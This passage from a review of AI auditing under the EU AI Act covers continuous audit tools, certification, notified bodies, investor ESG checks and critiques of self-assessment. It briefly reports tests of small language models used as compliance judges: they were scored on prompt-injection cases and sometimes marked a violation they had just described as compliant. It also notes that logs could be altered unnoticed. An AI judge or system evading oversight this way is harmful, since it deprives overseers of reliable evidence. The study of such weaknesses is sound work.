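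Some newer designs come much closer to the CAAI definition. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns articles of the Act into automatic tests for generative AI. One test changes only a demographic detail in a request and checks whether the output differs significantly. Warning signals have three levels. The mildest triggers an automatic robustness test within four hours, a more serious one adds a manual risk review within 48 hours, and the sudden appearance of a new capability triggers a full conformity assessment. The software labels its records by article, so an assessor can search for everything relevant to, say, Article 10.

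Established audit practice has been slower to change. Brackmann, in *Keeping AI in Check*, reviewed the literature and found that governance frameworks such as COBIT and ISO 19011 lack procedures for auditing AI continuously during development. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compared continuous auditing with annual, more frequent and ad hoc audits. They cite the 2022 Turku paper for the idea that continuous methods can keep pace with an AI system, but still consider continuous auditing the least mature option. They think it works best for controls around a model, such as access restrictions and logging, and as a complement to periodic audits. It spares staff repeated requests for evidence, but it needs heavy upfront investment, constant maintenance and digital skills that internal audit teams often lack. It also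 involves large amounts of sensitive data.

### Auditing the automated auditor

Minkkinen and colleagues raise a basic objection to their own proposal. If AI systems need auditing because they are opaque and unpredictable, an automated auditor might be opaque and unpredictable too. It would then need its own auditor, which would need another, and so on. They offer several replies.

One is to keep the tools simple and transparent. The bank's check easily meets this standard, because it divides one number by another and anyone can try it on made-up data. But simple tools can check only what can be counted, and whether a chatbot is honest about its limitations is a matter of judgement. Some developers now use language models to make such judgements.

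Dussert tested four small language models in this role. They answered yes-or-no questions about 49 pairs of prompts and responses, covering transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation and prompt injection (instructions written to make a model ignore its rules). The models' answers matched the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Changing the order of the questions cut agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Sometimes a model correctly described a violation in its reasoning and then marked the response as compliant.

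These models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the strongest current models may do far better. The set of cases is also small, and outside experts have yet to validate it. But Dussert's distinction between reliability and validity applies to judges of any size, since a judge that approves everything is perfectly consistent but detects nothing. In Dussert's system, a human must approve each model before it goes into use, and cases on which the judges disagree go to a human. Sending those cases to a human helps with borderline ones, but if all the judges share a blind spot, they will agree and no human will see the case.

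Another reply is to adapt the "three lines of defence" that many companies use. Operational managers control the risks in their own work, a separate risk function oversees them, and internal audit checks both. Internal auditors could then check the auditing tool as well, though evidence from financial auditing suggests that they might not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a review of the six largest UK audit firms by their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. None formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality, and five had no indicators for it. If specialist audit firms don't do this, a bank's internal audit team may not either.

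Minkkinen and colleagues also suggest standards and certificates for auditing products. A certificate would give the bank a reason to trust software that it didn't build, but the bank would then have to trust the certifier. Minkkinen and colleagues cite work on impact assessments by Metcalf and colleagues, who argue that this regress ends only when the assessors are legitimately accountable to a forum, which would mean that adding more software can't end it.

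Automation could also weaken human oversight, a central principle of AI ethics and a requirement of the Act. Minkkinen and colleagues think well-designed automation could strengthen it, because auditors who no longer process data by hand have more time for questions of interpretation. They give no evidence for this. The effect on oversight will depend heavily on the number of alarms. If the bank had kept its noisy one-day check, staff would soon have learned to ignore it. *Governance-as-Code* includes a safeguard against overload that compares the queue of cases with the capacity of the human reviewers.

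Even good reviewers depend on the system's records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that the Act's logging rule doesn't require logs that reveal tampering. If a provider can alter its logs unnoticed, it can alter the evidence for a continuous audit.

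## Who would do the auditing, and can audits keep AI risk in check?

A provider that keeps the logs and runs the checks controls most of the evidence about its own system. How far others should trust the results depends on who the auditors are, what they can see and who pays them. Minkkinen's papers suggest that internal auditors, specialist firms and investors, among others, could audit AI systems, but the Act requires few checks by outsiders.

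### A European ecosystem, expected and actual

The EU described a network of organisations for responsible AI before it had a law for them to apply. In *Co-Shaping an Ecosystem for Responsible AI*, Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki (2022) identified four expectations in EU documents. Together, these expectations form a "technological frame", a shared way of interpreting a technology and deciding what to do about it. Their earlier conference paper, *Towards Ecosystems for Responsible AI*, found four linked themes in five EU documents that give an idea of what the EU expected: trust is the foundation of responsible AI, ethics and competitiveness support each other, Europe's approach rests on its values, and Europe can lead the world.

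People working in the field responded with five types of "expectation work", deliberate efforts to create or negotiate expectations. Reproducing, translating and extending go along with the EU's frame, while scrutinising and rooting depart from it. The Turku group does expectation work too. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki extended the EU's expectations when they forecast that the Act may increase demand for continuous auditing. Such a forecast can help to fulfil itself if it persuades firms to build the tools.

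Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, went further and read the proposed Act as the plan for a Europe-wide auditing ecosystem. The proposal seldom mentioned audits, and mostly in its annexes. But they defined an audit broadly, as a structured check of an entity's behaviour against principles, rules or norms, so conformity assessment and post-market monitoring both counted, even when a company checked its own software.

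Mökander and colleagues thought external auditors have less reason to judge a system too favourably but can't see much of how the company built it, while internal auditors can see this and influence the design early but may collude with the people they check. They also thought that any stand-alone system would need a third-party assessment if harmonised standards did not yet exist. The proposal applied that rule only to biometrics, as the final Act does, so external auditors had a smaller role than they supposed.

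Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, deny that the AI Act creates an auditing ecosystem. They think such an ecosystem needs many kinds of independent auditor, who share their findings, adapt to new technology and involve the people affected. They contrast the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit every year and give vetted researchers access to data. The AI Act has no equivalent for high-risk systems.

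Part of this disagreement is about what "ecosystem" means. The Act assigns a set of roles, which is enough if that is all the word requires. But if an ecosystem must include auditors whom the provider neither chooses nor pays, the Act mostly provides public authorities, which generally act only after something looks wrong.

### How much work is there for auditors?

The final Act guarantees notified bodies little new work. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require a notified body. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, write that providers of biometric identification must use one, whereas Hartmann and colleagues call it optional. Each is right in some cases. A notified body is optional for providers that have applied official standards for the system itself and mandatory for the rest, so demand could shrink as those standards arrive. When police, immigration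 or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so private firms don't get that work.

Annex I products offer more auditing work, but much of it will go to bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts and now have to learn about AI. The supply of auditors has also been slow to develop, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to delay the high-risk duties. The delay gives providers less reason to pay for help now.

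None of this refutes the 2022 forecast, because Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki predicted demand for auditing *tools*. A company that assesses itself does not need an outside auditor but may well buy software. Smuha and Yeung also expect "flourishing new markets" in services that help organisations set up risk and quality management systems, but they doubt that these markets will protect anyone. Mökander and colleagues expected some additional voluntary demand from companies that want to show customers they do more than the law requires. Confirming these forecasts would require sales figures, and even a rise in sales could come mainly from customers' demands rather than from the Act.

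### What a certificate covers

An organisation can also pay a certifier to check it against ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard. The certifier examines how the organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles, risk processes and reviews. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for certifiers, such as the competence of their auditors. These requirements should make certificates more reliable without changing what they cover.

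These certificates cover the management system, not the AI system. For the bank whose credit model approves group B at 0.74 times the rate of group A, the certifier would check whether the bank assesses such risks, makes someone responsible for them, keeps records and acts when the model misses its target. If the bank had set its target at 0.70 through a proper process, its management system could still be in order. The certifier would not judge whether 0.74 is fair or lawful. The bank could also add another model next month under the same certificate.

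A certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, so growth in certificates would be weak evidence that the Act had created demand.

Smuha and Yeung give a medical example of what can go wrong. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required, and about 40,000 women in France received them. A reputable German notified body had approved the company. Under the procedure PIP had chosen, the certifier audited its quality management system and did not have to inspect the implants.

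The comparison fits some AI assessments better than others. Under the AI Act, a notified body also examines the technical documentation and can test the system, so it has a better chance of catching a false claim. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is closer to the PIP case, because the certifier focuses on the organisation's processes. Under internal control, no outsider examines the processes or the product.

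### Investors as auditors

Investors already use environmental, social and governance (ESG) analyses to judge companies on more than their finances. In *What about investors?*, Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022) interviewed experts to explore whether these analyses could also serve as ethics-based audits of AI. The idea is appealing partly because investors could push companies to do more than the law requires.

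The interviews suggested that this was some way off. AI was still fairly unfamiliar to investors, and ESG analysts had no established way to assess whether companies used it responsibly. AI could nonetheless be "material" in various industries, meaning important enough to affect an investment decision. The main obstacles were that standard metrics were lacking and that companies know far more about their AI than investors do.

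According to a summary of *Integrating ESG and AI*, a later project tried to supply the method. ESG investors and AI researchers interviewed 28 companies in eight sectors, then built an assessment framework. They chose companies partly for their willingness to share information, so the framework may work less well on secretive companies, which probably most need checking.

Even with good metrics, an analyst usually rates a company on what it discloses, without testing its systems. Materiality is also a poor guide to some harms. If the bank loses little money by turning away creditworthy applicants, its investors have little reason to object. Fines under the Act could change that, but investors would still need information. Mökander and colleagues noted that the 2021 proposal did not require providers to disclose publicly how they ensured compliance. They suggested that providers publish the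 assessment process, including the trade-offs they made. Publishing this would help investors as well as critics.

The possible auditors differ in what they can examine and in whose interests they work:

| Who checks | What they examine | Who pays | Role under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Its own processes and documents | The provider | Assesses most Annex III systems |
| Notified body | Quality system and documents, with power to test | The provider | Assesses some biometric systems and many products |
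| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | The management system | The organisation | None |
| ESG analyst | Mainly what the company discloses | Investors | None |
| Researcher or journalist | Whatever they can reach from outside | Universities, funders, media | No special right of access |
| Public authority | Documents, data and sometimes the system | The state | Mostly investigates after sale |

### Whom the audits are meant to serve

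In *Ethics-based AI auditing*, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024) reviewed research on audits that check AI against ethical principles. They narrowed 3,331 database records to 110 studies and found 30 more by following up references. Of these 140, they kept the 93 with a sustained discussion of ethical principles. All appeared before March 2022, so the review describes the field before ChatGPT and the final Act.

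They then recorded whom each study was meant to help, and a study could count for several groups. Developers and deployers came first with 31 studies, followed by the wider public (30), researchers (25), auditors (23), users (17) and regulators (16). The public's high rank is a little misleading, because most of those studies aimed to help people indirectly, through fairer systems, and gave them nothing they could use themselves.

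Managers were missing altogether, which surprised Laine and colleagues because managers should want to know whether their systems meet requirements. They also considered investors neglected, although their own group had already produced a study of investors. These two gaps weaken the market forecast. Managers approve the budget for an audit, and researchers had written little to persuade them. Laine and colleagues left open whether there is demand for broader ethics-based auditing.

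The studies also covered a narrow range of subjects. More than 80 of the 93 discussed justice and fairness, often in terms of bias, and none discussed sustainability, dignity or solidarity. Laine and colleagues suggest that bias is a popular topic because researchers can measure it formally and reduce it by technical means. They sorted 31 ways of defining fairness, bias, transparency and accountability, and found that 22 concerned processes and nine concerned outcomes. An auditor who followed this literature might therefore spend more time on how a bank built its lending model than on who received loans.

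### The case against relying on audits

Smuha and Yeung criticise the design of the Act, and Hartmann and colleagues dispute Mökander's reading of it. Most of the critics do not address Minkkinen's papers, but their objections apply to the Turku work wherever it relies on the organisation to choose the norms and run the checks. The more direct problems are the AIGA framework's dependence on an organisation's own risk tolerance and the regress of auditing the auditor, which the continuous auditing paper itself raises.

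Smuha and Yeung argue that companies that certify themselves are more likely to break the rules. Their main example is a study by Larson and Jordan, who compared toy recalls over two years and found them 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers can assess their own toys, than in the US, where a third party must test them. Smuha and Yeung add that if an AI provider falsely declares that it followed a standard, nobody may notice until an authority has reason to suspect a risk.

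The toy figures are suggestive, but recalls depend on how hard regulators look as well as how many products are unsafe, and the EU and US differ in more than their testing rules. Mökander and colleagues report that the Commission defended self-assessment on the grounds that providers are best placed to intervene early and that expertise in AI auditing was only starting to develop. An outsider who doesn't understand the system may add little besides cost. The slow designation of assessment bodies makes this defence more plausible for now. But the defence is a reason to phase in outside assessment, as Article 43(6) allows, and it gets weaker as auditors gain experience.

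Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu used the term "audit-washing" in 2022 for audits that make an AI system look acceptable without properly testing it. Hartmann and colleagues write that a company can, for example, ignore findings that threaten its business, or try many fairness measures and report the one that looks best. They also cite the payments company Wirecard, which passed several external audits before journalists exposed its fraud.

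Continuous auditing can partly address this if the bank has to set its measure and threshold before the model goes live, because it then can't choose flattering ones afterwards. It can still choose lenient ones beforehand, so an outsider needs to see the choice and the reasons for it. External auditors don't necessarily solve the problem, as Wirecard shows. Its auditors were external, but the company paid them, as providers pay notified bodies.

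Smuha and Yeung doubt that engineers can turn fundamental rights into technical standards. Inspectors can measure a chemical, but whether someone has violated a right depends on the context and on whether there was a good enough justification. The standards bodies' rules nonetheless call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". Large companies have the staff and money to dominate the drafting of standards, while few civil society groups have experience of it.

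Mökander and colleagues want almost the opposite. They think the Act's concepts are too vague to audit and should become verifiable criteria, because unclear rules invite box-ticking. Without standards, each provider would also decide alone what the law means. In the bank example, both sides seem to have a point. A standard could require the bank to measure approval rates by group, explain its threshold and keep the results. But choosing between equal approval rates and equal treatment of creditworthy applicants is a political decision, and if a committee wrote one of them into a standard, the presumption of conformity would give that decision legal weight.

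**Access for outsiders.** Hartmann and colleagues want researchers, journalists and civil society groups to have legal access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. The Gender Shades study supports their case. It tested commercial face analysis software through the interfaces that customers used, and several products later worked better for black women. Regular US government tests had failed to measure such differences between groups. But outsiders' access varies greatly. Those who studied the Austrian employment service's algorithm had only documents, while those who examined Rotterdam's welfare fraud system could work with the model in detail. The group AlgorithmWatch stopped studying Instagram with data donated by users after Facebook objected.

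Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that outside auditors may lack skills or money, leak trade secrets, or choose whichever measure shows harm. They propose confidentiality agreements, legal protection for auditors and public funding, and they expect other researchers to catch mistakes. Those researchers would need access too, so the risk of mistakes is a reason to widen access. They also think civil society groups would not risk their reputation on weak claims, which seems optimistic, since an alarming finding can attract attention and donations. The Act does give public authorities some access. They can obtain documents and, if those don't settle whether someone has breached fundamental rights, arrange tests. With enough staff, they could do some of the checks that outsiders can't.

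Birhane, Raji and their co-authors found in 2024 that audit tools do too little for accountability. That may be partly out of date, since newer designs such as *Governance-as-Code* send serious warnings to human reviewers. But better software can't solve the whole problem. Under a definition that Laine and colleagues quote from Loi and Spielkamp, accountability requires that someone is responsible, that they must give reasons, and that someone else can impose sanctions. A tool can record who was responsible and what reasons they gave, but only a body with power over the audited organization can impose sanctions.

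### The "easy" and the "hard" problem

In *Discerning Between the “easy” and “Hard” Problems of AI Governance*, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2023) distinguish two problems to limit what people should expect from organisational governance. The "easy" problem is aligning an organisation's AI with laws, values and norms, which organisations can provisionally solve by governing data, algorithms and systems suitably. The "hard" problem is how AI, as a general-purpose technology, transforms organisations and societies. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki see this as a continuing effort to make sense of change, and warn that partial solutions may create new issues.

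Job losses and autonomous weapons belong to the hard problem, so this answers critics who complain that a bias audit can't deal with them. But Smuha and Yeung, and Hartmann and colleagues, doubt that audits solve even the *easy* problem, and this doesn't address their doubts. They ask whether a company's own checks can show that it follows the law, and who could tell if they didn't. The easy problem also contains political questions, even when everyone agrees on the facts, as the bank's choice between definitions of fairness shows.

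Minkkinen and Mäntymäki argue that solving the easy problem also helps with the hard one, because responsible practices create virtuous cycles. A plausible mechanism is that if banks monitor their models and report failures, regulators learn how AI is changing lending and can respond sooner.

But good governance in each organisation can leave the wider problem unaddressed. Suppose every bank in a country buys the same credit model, and each audits it properly. Anyone the model wrongly rejects then can't get a loan from any bank, even though every bank passed its audit. Good audits could even speed up the changes that make up the hard problem. A company that trusts its ranking software may feel safe using it to replace more of its recruiters.

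The claim is therefore most plausible where the wider harm is the sum of many local failures, such as widespread discrimination by badly tested models, and least plausible where the harm comes from the number of organisations using AI or from their all using the same system. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki reached it by combining existing theories. Researchers could test it by comparing industries that use AI to a similar degree but govern it differently, to see whether the better-governed ones do less overall damage to workers and customers.
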